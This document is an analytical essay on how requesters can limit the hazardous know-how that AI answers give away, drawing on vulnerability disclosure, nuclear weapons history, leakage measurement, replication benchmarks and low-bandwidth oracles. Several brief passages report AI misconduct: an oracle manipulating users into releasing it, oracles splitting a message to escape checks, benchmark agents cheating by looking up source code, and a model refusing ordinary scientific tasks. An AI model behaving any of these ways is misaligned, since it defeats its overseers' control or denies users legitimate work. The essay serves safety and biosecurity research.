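# Requesting AI deliverables in forms that limit reuse of hazardous know-how

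## What an AI deliverable gives away besides the result

A *deliverable* is whatever an AI system produces in response to a request, such as a yes or no, a program, a proof, a design or a long report. With some deliverables, a careful reader may learn to produce others like them. That is a benefit in most fields, but in a few, such as work on dangerous pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on computer systems, it can give people a skill that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody meant to teach them. Requesters can lower that risk by choosing a form of answer that gives them what they need but reveals little of the skill behind it.

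There are four main ways to limit the hazardous know-how a deliverable gives away. A requester can ask for a *narrow artifact*, an object or program that does one job and comes without an explanation of how the AI made it. If the worry is an attack, the requester can ask for a usable defense, such as a vaccine or a software fix, instead of an account of how the attack works. A requester can also split a result across teams so that no team has enough to reproduce the whole. And someone can redact chosen parts of the *derivation* (the reasoning, method and data the AI used to reach the result) before passing the result on.

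All four try to withhold *know-how*, which is knowledge that lets its holder produce more results of the same kind, not just use this one. A tenant can use a key without having the locksmith's know-how.

### Why honesty is not enough

A deceptive AI raises problems of its own, but even a perfectly honest one raises this problem, because the danger lies in who ends up with a true answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information from the definition.

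Hazardous know-how can spread even when the requester means well. A colleague may keep a copy, an intruder may steal one, or a well-intentioned reader may see that the method works more widely and publish the general version. Bostrom describes a military example in which a state pays for research into new weapons and tactics, enemy spies steal the blueprints or the idea leaks, and the state later faces its own inventions. A request to a capable AI can likewise create information worth stealing. The theft can also be easier, because a thief who finds the AI's explanations in someone's inbox doesn't need to steal the AI itself.

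In his paper, Bostrom lists ways that knowledge can cause harm, but he declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information, so the paper cannot justify a policy of withholding by itself. He also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable and work harder to get it.

### A flaw in a file-reading library

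Many programs do not read image, sound or document files with code of their own. They rely on a shared library, a package of ready-made code that thousands of other programs use as well. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in one of these libraries, such that a specially made file could give its sender control of the program that opens it. The AI could deliver

- a general account of how to find flaws of this kind,
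- a report on this one flaw,
- a patch, meaning a change to the code that removes the flaw, or
- only the statement that a flaw exists.

An answer of this sort can convey the result (this flaw, or its repair), the method (how one finds such flaws) and the fact that the problem can be solved. Bostrom's categories are similar but not identical. His *data hazard* covers specifics, such as a blueprint. His *idea hazard* covers a general idea that gives a well-prepared developer enough guidance, and he notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible is sometimes enough. Result and method can overlap, since a blueprint is a result but also contains much of the method.

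Software security researchers have long experience with all four deliverables, much of it at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software from Google and other vendors. The team reports each flaw privately, gives the vendor 90 days to fix it, and then publishes the technical details. The team's FAQ on this policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, revised July 2025) makes it possible to tell what a thief would learn from each deliverable.

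A thief who gets the general account gains know-how he can use against other software libraries, even after the first flaw is fixed. Project Zero nonetheless publishes its research methods. It argues that attackers increasingly keep what they know to themselves, and that defenders fall behind unless someone does good attack research in public. That seems right for software, where a vendor can usually repair a flaw within weeks, but the argument applies poorly to a pathogen for which no vaccine exists.

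The report is worth less to a thief. Project Zero says that turning one of its typical reports into a working attack takes substantial further research, since a report usually covers only one link in a chain of flaws, and that anyone able to do the rest could probably have found a comparable flaw unaided. But Project Zero has a stake in publishing, and its argument depends on how much work the further research takes, which a thief with a capable AI might reduce considerably. People can also learn from the reports as examples, especially from a large collection. Project Zero hopes its published reports will help new researchers enter the field, and by July 2025 its tracker held more than 2,000 vulnerabilities.

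A patch can reveal a flaw even if it never mentions it. Attackers study patches in both source and compiled form, and Project Zero has seen them quickly work out the full details even when the vendor and researcher withheld the technical data. It therefore treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. A skilled attacker can thus learn roughly as much from the patch as from the report. Unlike the report, the patch also fixes the flaw, but it protects users only once it reaches them. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", the period in which the maker of a component has a fix ready but the firms that build the component into their products have not yet adopted it. During this gap, an attacker with the patch can work out the flaw while users still lack the fix.

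The remaining case is the bare statement that a flaw exists. Since July 2025 Project Zero has been trialling a policy of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor, the product, the filing date and the 90-day deadline. It publishes nothing else until the deadline, so a thief who reads the notice learns which product to examine but not what flaw to look for. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint". An early entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), which is close to the example of the invented library, records that Dolby received a report about its Unified Decoder on 27 June 2025, with a deadline of 25 September. Google Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is trying the same policy for its own reports.

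### When bare existence is news

Project Zero considers this last disclosure almost worthless to an attacker, because everyone knows that all sufficiently complex software contains vulnerabilities. By contrast, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, written in the McCarthy years, that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. He thought the one secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built. Once that was known, others would build one in a few years, because capable scientists and laboratories were so widely distributed.

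The fifty per cent isn't based on any measurement. The disagreement with Project Zero is still smaller than it looks, because the value of the news depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose an outsider thinks a search would succeed with probability *p*, values success at *V*, and expects the search to cost *C*. The search is worth starting if *pV* exceeds *C*. News that somebody else has succeeded raises the probability to *q*, which draws in people for whom *C* lies between *pV* and *qV*, a range of width (*q* − *p*)*V*. With flaws in complex software, *p* is close to 1 before any announcement, so *q* can hardly exceed it and few people change their plans. With a weapon that nobody had ever built, *p* was much lower and *V* was enormous, so the range could be much wider.

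So the bare statement gives little away when both the flaw and the library are ordinary, but this does not hold in every case. Outsiders would learn more from it if experts had combed the library for decades and believed it clean, or if the notice revealed that the AI had found a whole new class of flaw. Naming the product also matters. Bostrom uses the term *attention hazard* for the harm done by pointing at a promising spot, even one already known to the public, because an adversary otherwise faces a vast search over possible ways to do damage.

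### What a document cannot carry

Part of a method is hard to convey in writing. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie distinguishes *explicit* knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, from *tacit* knowledge, which nobody has put completely into words and perhaps nobody can. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Most adults can do it, but hardly any could explain how, and children learn it by practice.

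MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on people's tacit skills. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would be, in an important though qualified sense, uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them instead of copying them.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* draws part of its evidence from Soviet espionage. In June 1945 a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first bomb design. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with first-rate physicists and the highest political priority, but by the paper's account the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than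 the Americans and ended with a noticeably different design, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. The Soviet delay is ambiguous evidence, because producing the material in a country wrecked by war was itself a huge task. But the British result supports the same conclusion, as do the two sociologists' interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, in which designers insisted that their computer models had not replaced judgement.

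MacKenzie lists reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Earlier programs show latecomers how hard the task is, which is also Wiener's point, related industries teach some of the same skills, and there may be simpler routes to a crude version. The tacit part is also sometimes small. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts how Iranian engineers with ample written information kept losing equipment to an assembly mistake they couldn't at first identify. They found it by trial and error, which probably took weeks. She also observes that states with successful programs mostly sent their own scientists abroad to train, as one would expect if the missing knowledge passes from person to person.

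In a field that depends heavily on practised skill, a thief who gets only a document still needs a long time to learn to use it, and withholding part of the document makes that take longer. There is less protection in the library example, because attackers can quickly reconstruct a flaw from its patch. An AI may also be able to write down know-how that no human expert has, since such knowledge stays unwritten partly because experts have limited patience. A system that answers every follow-up question from a struggling beginner also does some of what a master does for an apprentice. The way to find out how much know-how people can recover from a given deliverable is to have them try.

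### Where the idea of the limited request comes from

No single paper seems to have proposed the four measures together. The practice of asking a powerful AI for bounded things comes from a related debate about how to keep control of the AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence) as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. If told to paint one car pink, it does so and stops. Bostrom calls this kind of AI a "genie", and one that pursues its own long-term goals in the world a "sovereign". An "oracle", which only answers questions, is a narrower kind of genie.

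Genies might be easier to make safe. A genie can check with its users before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Describing a safe cure for cancer, though hard, may also be easier than describing everything that people value. Arbital names moral hazard as the disadvantage, because users face temptation for as long as they have the genie. Limiting the task doesn't remove that temptation or restrict what users learn from the answers.

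In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed starting from a learning system with as little built-in knowledge as possible, tutoring copies of it in single specialties, and resetting them after each task so that they carry nothing forward. These specialists "complete assigned tasks by delivering answers". Drexler warned that someone could combine safe specialists into a risky system. The same worry applies to answers, which a patient collector can also combine. But his restrictions limit only what the machine knows. He also wants an AI engineering system to present its designs to users and explain them, and in fields where know-how is the hazard, a careful requester would leave out that explanation first.

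## Measuring leakage with reconstruction exercises

Anyone who words a request to hold back know-how needs to measure how much the answer still reveals. *Leakage* is how much a deliverable improves someone's ability to recover the know-how behind it. Computer scientists who study programs that handle secrets have a formula for a similar quantity. Nobody can supply the formula's values for a pathogen or a weapon, but it helps clarify what a practical test has to measure.

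### The adversary's best guess

The formula comes from *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a system's visible outputs reveal about what it conceals. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure called *g-leakage*, which compares the best result an adversary can expect before and after seeing an output.

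Let *x* be the secret, here the method behind the deliverable, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability the adversary gives to each possible method at the start. He chooses a guess *w*, and a *gain function* *g*(*w*, *x*) puts a number between 0 and 1 on what that guess earns him if the method is really *x*. Before he has seen anything, his best expected gain is

*G*₀ = max over *w* of ( Σ over *x* of *p*(*x*) · *g*(*w*, *x*) )

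Then he sees a deliverable *y*. Write *C*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that method *x* produces deliverable *y*. He can now choose his guess to suit the deliverable, so his best expected gain becomes

*G*₁ = Σ over *y* of ( max over *w* of ( Σ over *x* of *p*(*x*) · *C*(*y*|*x*) · *g*(*w*, *x*) ) )

The leakage is the ratio *G*₁/*G*₀ or, in bits, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely methods, and the adversary gets one guess at the right one. His chance of success is 0.1%. If the deliverable rules out all but 10 of the methods, his chance rises to 10%. This is an increase by a factor of 100, so the deliverable has leaked about 6.6 bits.

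Measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of gain function. Alvim et al. allow for an adversary who profits from guessing something close to the secret, a part of it, a property of it, or the whole secret within some number of tries. If the adversary in the example gets 100 tries instead of one, he starts with a 10% chance and ends with certainty, so the same deliverable leaks only a factor of 10. With 1,000 tries it leaks nothing, because he would have found the method anyway. A deliverable therefore helps the adversary most when attempts are slow or expensive. Someone attacking his own copy of a software library can try thousands of things in a day, but a failed laboratory procedure may take him weeks.

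The requester usually doesn't know what the adversary believed beforehand. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a cautious way around this, the *g-capacity*, which is the largest leakage over all possible starting beliefs. *G*₁ also averages over every deliverable the AI might have produced, while the requester has only one of them. Suppose that, in the one-guess example, 99 deliverables in 100 reveal nothing and the remaining one names the method. The average leakage is then a factor of about 11, which greatly overstates the leakage from the 99 and greatly understates it for the one that names the method. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) instead measures what a single observed output gives the adversary, and proves that these values average out to the usual *G*₁.

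None of this fixes the formula's main defect for present purposes, which is that it counts information as leaked if the deliverable contains it at all, however long an adversary would need to extract it. A software patch that contains enough information to identify a flaw counts as leaking the flaw completely, whether finding it would take an afternoon or a year. But the requester may have withheld the method only to gain a year's delay, so a useful test has to measure how long extraction takes.

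### Three teams

In a *reconstruction exercise*, a team tries to recover a withheld method from the deliverable and public sources, and the organizers record how long it takes. One team isn't enough, because it might have found the method just as quickly without the deliverable. A better exercise uses three teams and runs roughly as follows.

1. The organizers write down what counts as recovery. Copying the deliverable doesn't count. The team has to produce a further result of the same kind, and someone who knows the withheld method has to judge it.
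2. They recruit three teams of similar skill, with the same public literature, computers, AI tools and deadline, and set all three the same goal.
3. They tell one team nothing more. They tell another only that a solution exists. They hand the deliverable to the remaining team.
4. They keep the teams apart and log every exchange with outsiders.
5. They record when each team reaches the goal, and when it passes stages fixed in advance.

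Suppose, for illustration, that the team that knows nothing needs 12 months, the team that knows a solution exists needs 8, and the team with the deliverable needs 2. The team with the deliverable saves 10 months, but 4 of those come from knowing that a solution exists. Wiener guessed that this share was "fifty per cent", and in this example it is 40%.

A more careful form of answer can recover only the other 6 months. If a team given a narrower deliverable finished in 7 months, the deliverable would have saved it only one month more than the news of success alone, and there would be little point in trimming it further. The requester could recover the first 4 months only by concealing that the AI had succeeded at all, which is hard once anyone uses the result in public.

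The team that knows nothing is the hardest to run fairly, because people hired for a year to look for a method will suspect that one exists. The organizers can weaken that suspicion by mixing in problems that have no known solution and telling the team they have done so. They also need several teams in each condition, or they will mistake one gifted member's skill for an effect of the deliverable. They can't reuse people, because nobody can forget a deliverable they have studied.

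### When the team fails

Three separate teams failing to reconstruct the method from the deliverable doesn't show that the method is safe. If each team had a 63% chance of success, three independent teams would all fail about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a 63% chance by the usual statistical standard. Lowering that upper limit to below 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

Even 29 failures would only be evidence about teams like the ones tested. A government could hire better people, pay them for longer, and wait for a stronger AI. A success is much more informative, because one is enough to show that recovery is possible. For example, outsiders took about two months to reconstruct circuits that Google had withheld. A failure can still be useful if the organizers note where the team got stuck, since that identifies which missing piece prevented recovery.

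If the exercise succeeds, the team has written a new account of the withheld method, probably including mistakes to avoid, and several more people know it. The team's reading list is also hazardous because it picks out the few useful publications from thousands of useless ones. The organizers therefore have to guard the team's notes as closely as the original derivation. If they can, they should use a harmless problem of similar difficulty instead, although they then have to argue that the two problems are similarly difficult.

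### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed US nuclear weapons, began an exercise of this sort called the Nth Country Experiment. "Nth country" then meant whichever state might acquire the bomb next. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, explains that the laboratory wanted to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons work could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with new doctorates, agreed to work on it half-time for a year. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The laboratory formally ended the experiment in April 1967, after the designers had put in three person-years of work.

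They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for unclassified calculations and technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. They had to put any questions to their supporting committee in writing. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes Frank as explaining that the laboratory wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert's reaction can reveal to the team that an idea is wrong without leaving any record.

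The designers were forbidden to see any weapons secrets, but they held security clearances for them because American law treated whatever they worked out as secret from the moment they created it. Their daily notes went into 35 classified notebooks.

The rules made the team slower than a real one. Frank thought its members lacked the feedback they would have got from explaining and defending their work to talented colleagues with other backgrounds. The designers reported spending a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers. Early on, they also postponed or dropped some questions for fear of looking foolish to the senior staff who would read them. They chose a harder type of design than they needed to, partly because it was more interesting, and wrote that they could have submitted the easier one much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby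 and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. So three person-years is a poor estimate of the least time a country would need, even with people this good. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The designers concluded that they could make no valid technical comparison with wartime Los Alamos, which had more people, more experience and a stronger sense of purpose. They did name two advantages of their own, which were the knowledge that a bomb could be built and the large scientific literature published since 1945. Wiener stressed the first of these, but General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, had already done so in 1945. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr,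 2003) quotes his testimony.

Livermore ran only one of the three teams, the one that knew a solution existed. Without a team that lacked this knowledge or a team that had a stolen document, the experiment can't show how many months the knowledge saved, or how many more the document would have saved. Wartime Los Alamos can't serve as the team that lacked the knowledge, because it differed from the Livermore team in nearly every other way.

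It isn't certain that the designers succeeded. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the censors removed every passage of the summary report that would settle the matter. The surviving parts of Eby and Germain's review are unfavorable. The laboratory's calculations, made with computer programs the designers didn't have, disagreed with the designers' figures, and the reviewers thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The best evidence of success Wellerstein could find was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein concluded that outsiders couldn't show the design was a flop, but that there was no evidence it was a success either.

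The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion somewhat. In one, a notice from the late 1960s, the State Department told officials that the three physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". In another, Frank told his audience that the experiment's success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. These documents are better evidence than a man's recollection in old age, because officials wrote them at the time. Still, the State Department was repeating what Livermore had told it, Livermore was judging its own exercise, and the numbers behind the verdict remain classified. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the laboratory considered the experiment a success, but they can't check whether the laboratory was right.

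Anyone running such an exercise today could avoid part of this trouble by publishing the standard for success beforehand and naming independent judges to apply it. The danger of the material is harder to avoid, and more than fifty years after the experiment, the Energy Department still withholds the list of public books and papers that the designers read.

### A trial with novices

Three physicists are too few to tell us much about people in general. A randomized trial in biology offers a better design, although it tested access to AI rather than access to a deliverable. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a sensitive procedure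 in virology. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and 76 could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The only training they received was in safety and, briefly, in using LLMs. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

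The organizers registered the design and the main measure of success before the work began. An independent statistician made the random draw. Two coordinators, who took no part in judging the results, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work so that the graders couldn't tell whose it was.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, so this result is weak evidence that AI made no difference or slightly reduced success. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

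The AI group appeared to do better on partial progress. The organizers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. Still, it suggests that an exercise that records only who finished may miss most of what a source of help contributes.

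Two smaller findings concern tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group grew cells in culture without a teacher, although experts had thought the task required skills learned from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Video can evidently convey some of the skill that text leaves out, so requesters who are concerned about written derivations should be at least as concerned about video versions.

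An organizer could turn this trial into a test of leakage by giving participants the deliverable instead of access to AI. Both groups in the trial knew that others had done the tasks before, so they correspond to the two teams that know a solution exists, one with extra help and one without. A test of leakage would need a much larger pilot, since even the experts who forecast this trial's results expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The organizer should also settle in advance who may release the results. For this trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publication and approved it.

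The numbers are dated. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, got GPT-5 only on day 28, and never carried out the procedure from end to end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do, and that warning applies even more now that several newer generations are in use.

### AI agents as the reconstructing team

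AI agents could make reconstruction exercises much cheaper. An organizer can run hundreds of copies of the same agent, and each copy starts with no memory of earlier attempts, so identical teams can be tested in all three conditions. Agents are also a realistic choice, because someone who steals a deliverable will probably give it to one.

Many benchmarks ask agents to reproduce published research, and they differ mainly in how much the agent gets to start with. CORE-Bench (2024) supplies the original code and asks the agent to rerun it. PaperBench (2025) withholds the code and asks the agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, and compares several levels of access directly. It sorts 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference by what was released with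 them. When code, data and the trained model were all available, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the papers. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code.

A requester would like to see roughly that curve, with success falling as she withholds more. But researchers chose what to release with their own papers, and the papers without code may be harder. A proper test of leakage would take one result and remove pieces step by step. AutoExperiment, another benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, comes closer by hiding up to five functions in the working code of four papers.

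Outside machine learning, even the strongest agents usually fail to reproduce a whole result. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents 93 papers on subjects from antennas to computational chemistry, along with the specialist software each required. It reran every submission from scratch and graded only the rerun's output. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 papers (14%). It earned 59% of the available marks on average, so it often made substantial progress without finishing. Seventy-one of the papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. Average marks ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so a leakage figure from one field is a poor guide to leakage in another. *PRBench* (2026), which tested agents on 30 physics papers earlier in the year, reported a best score of 34% and no complete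 reproductions.

Two other benchmarks withhold the paper. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from a published study, along with the data and the criteria for judging an answer, but not the study's method or findings. These agents were in much the same position as the team that knows only that a solution exists. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the true findings it recovered, although the agents ran on models from 2025.

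The agents in the other benchmark were more like a thief with a narrow artifact. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, giving them each working program and its manual but no source code. No model fully rebuilt any program. The most successful, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The agents could run each program but couldn't read its file, although a real thief would start by reading it.

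Agents seldom recovered a method even when given the full paper, but they often gave up early, so these results may understate what they can do. In *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. In MirrorCode, where agents rebuild programs that they can query but not read, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its allowance. A thief would tell the agent to continue, so organizers who want to learn what a thief could recover should do the same.

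Refusals can also be mistaken for low leakage. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 declined 11 of the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*, all of them ordinary published science, and the organizers had to pass those tasks to another model. Refusals would presumably be more common in a hazardous field, and a careless organizer might record each one as a failure to reconstruct, even though an adversary would look for a model that doesn't refuse.

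Partial success matters more here than on a leaderboard. The agents in *PAPERBENCHX* did best at building and running a model of the experiment (about 62% of the marks for each, averaged over agents) and worst at confirming that the result was right (43%). An adversary with some training could confirm the result without the agent's help. Pairing an agent with a competent person would therefore be more informative than testing the agent alone. Organizers should grade either kind of exercise stage by stage.

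Other problems can make the results overstate or understate leakage. An agent may have seen the answer in its training data, or may find it online. When Yang and colleagues let agents use the internet and told them not to cheat, their automated judges flagged three of the four models on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the original source code. In a reconstruction exercise, an agent can legitimately search public sources, because a thief would, but each search also reveals to an outside company what the organizers are working on. Using a saved copy of the relevant literature on an isolated computer avoids this disclosure.

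The choice of agent matters most when the AI that made the deliverable also plays the reconstructing team. Because it has already found the method once, it may recover it as fast without the deliverable as with it. The teams in all three conditions then finish at the same time, and the measured leakage is zero. Yet the same deliverable could enable a thief with only a weaker model to recover the method. Organizers should use models that the thief could plausibly obtain, especially *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and repeat the exercise as better ones appear.

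These benchmarks run entirely on computers, so they can't test whether someone can carry out a delicate laboratory procedure by hand. Agents are still useful as a first screen. If a cheap agent recovers the method from the deliverable, the requester knows that this form of answer reveals too much and doesn't need to pay and clear a human team to find out. She still needs the human team if the agent fails.

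## Asking for a narrow artifact instead of an explanation

When a reconstruction exercise shows that a deliverable reveals too much, the simplest remedy is to ask for a smaller one. Suppose an engineer wants an AI's help with heat-resistant alloys, a harmless subject with the same structure as the dangerous ones. The AI could give her six kinds of answer, each of which usually lets a reader do more than the one before.

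| Answer | In the alloy example | Size | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | Whether a named alloy survives at 1,100 °C | 1 bit | Keep or drop that alloy |
| One value | The best furnace temperature, to the nearest degree | 11 bits | Treat that alloy properly |
| One object | A recipe with the proportions of ten metals | About 100 bits | Make one new alloy |
| A program | A 200-kilobyte file that predicts the strength of any alloy | Up to 1.6 million bits | Rate any alloy, and perhaps read the method out of the code |
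| A method | Twenty pages on how to search for such alloys | About 500,000 bits | Find more alloys |
| A theory | An account of why such alloys resist heat | From a page upwards | Invent methods for other materials too |

An answer's size only limits how much information it can contain. The twenty-page method is shorter than the program, but a reader can learn more from it. The program's file is large enough to hold the method three times over, so someone who asks for a program instead of an explanation may receive both.

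An engineer who understands nothing about the program can also run it on a million made-up recipes and keep the best ones. In a hazardous field, a tool this general would be dangerous even if nobody could read its code, so a narrow artifact has to be limited to one job.

### What a few bits can carry

A deliverable of *n* bits can be any one of at most 2ⁿ different messages. This limits how much it can help an adversary, whatever he believed beforehand and whatever he is trying to guess. In the leakage formula, *G*₁ is a sum with one term for each possible deliverable. No term can exceed *G*₀, because *C*(*y*|*x*) is a probability and so is at most 1. There are at most 2ⁿ terms, so

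*G*₁ ≤ 2ⁿ · *G*₀

A single yes-or-no answer can at most double an adversary's expected gain. If he had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the method, the answer raises it to at most two in a million.

A yes-or-no answer can confirm a method even though it is too short to describe one. If an adversary has narrowed the options to two equally likely candidates, one honest answer only doubles his chance of choosing correctly, but that takes him from 50% to certainty and ends his search. Yes-or-no answers are therefore safest when the recipient knows little.

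Answers also add up, and twenty of them can identify one method out of a million if each question halves the remaining candidates. This makes the Livermore laboratory's worry about raised eyebrows reasonable, because an expert's expression reveals about one bit per question and the designers had years to ask.

The count has to include everything the reader can observe. A refusal is a third possible answer to a yes-or-no question. If the AI can send its answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing can carry almost 10 more bits. Even an honest AI leaks information this way, since an answer that takes three weeks suggests a hard problem. The operators can stop this leak by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

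### Oracles with a short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "low-bandwidth oracle", a question-answering AI that can only choose from a list of permitted answers. The most extreme version answers a single question with yes or no. They wanted to stop a very intelligent AI from talking its users into releasing it. If the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do that, they can allow any shorter message.

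Answers that are safe separately may not be safe when combined. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so it needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the two might each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, so that neither oracle can gain from the combination.

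That remedy doesn't work for know-how. Oracles have to coordinate to split a manipulative message between them, but a person can remember and combine their honest answers about a method without that coordination. The operators would have to limit either the total number of answers on a subject or the questions people can ask. Arbital allows for limiting the questions, which are "possibly from some restricted question set".

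A channel this narrow suits a requester who can already list the candidates. An engineer with 32 alloys and the money to test one needs only 5 bits, and the test will show her whether the alloy is any good. The same goes for a laboratory choosing which of several vaccine candidates to try first. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of picking the research project most likely to succeed. It would be hard to tell afterwards whether the oracle had chosen well, so they suggest also funding a project drawn at random and comparing the two.

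The answer should also not change the outcome. If an oracle announces which share will do best next week, investors may buy that share and make the forecast come true, whereas announcing an alloy's melting point does not change the melting point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, has discussed a stricter design. The operators write down a mathematical statement in advance. The AI looks for a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics, and sends it to a simple checking program. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the checker with the proof still inside, so nobody ever sees the proof.

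The operators can believe a 1 even if they distrust the AI, as long as the checker works and the axioms are sound. They learn much less from a 0, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or chosen not to send one. The larger drawback is that people with an urgent problem seldom have an exact statement whose proof would settle it. Most of the work in a new field goes into finding the right statement, and if the AI starts suggesting statements, its answers become long again. Software is a partial exception, because "this repaired library never writes outside its own memory" can be written as a mathematical statement.

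These channels can't supply anything the requester hasn't thought of. An engineer with no candidates needs at least a recipe, and if she has thousands of cases to decide, she probably needs a program.

### Can a program hide how it works?

If the deliverable is a program, limiting its size offers little protection. Even a file of a few kilobytes can contain a powerful method, since many such methods take only a page of code. The requester would have to rely on the code being unreadable.

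*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. Alice has discovered a faster way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break a common kind of encryption, but not the method itself. So she runs the program through an *obfuscator*, which rewrites it to do exactly the same thing in a form nobody can understand. Ideally the result would be a *virtual black box*, meaning Bob could learn nothing from the file that he couldn't learn by sending inputs to the program and reading the outputs.

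Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof starts with two small programs built around two secret random strings, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long.

1. Program *C* outputs *b* when its input is *a*. On every other input it outputs zeros.
2. Program *D* takes another program as its input and runs it on *a*. It outputs 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.
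3. Suppose Bob can only send inputs to the two programs. To get anything but zeros he has to guess a secret string, and with *k* = 100 his chance is about one in 10³⁰ per attempt. In practice he can't tell *C* from a program *Z* that always outputs zeros.
4. Now suppose Bob has the files, however badly scrambled. He gives the file of *C* to *D* as input and gets a 1. If he had been given *Z* instead, he would almost certainly have got a 0.

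So Bob learns something from the files that he couldn't have learned by sending inputs. Scrambling can't prevent this, because a scrambled *C* must still turn *a* into *b*. The proof extends the result to a single file by joining *C* and *D* into one program with a switch that selects between them. Bob then feeds one half to the other. Programs with a fixed input length need an extra step, since an obfuscated program may be too long to be its own input. In that case, *D* lets Bob run *C* piece by piece on encrypted values.

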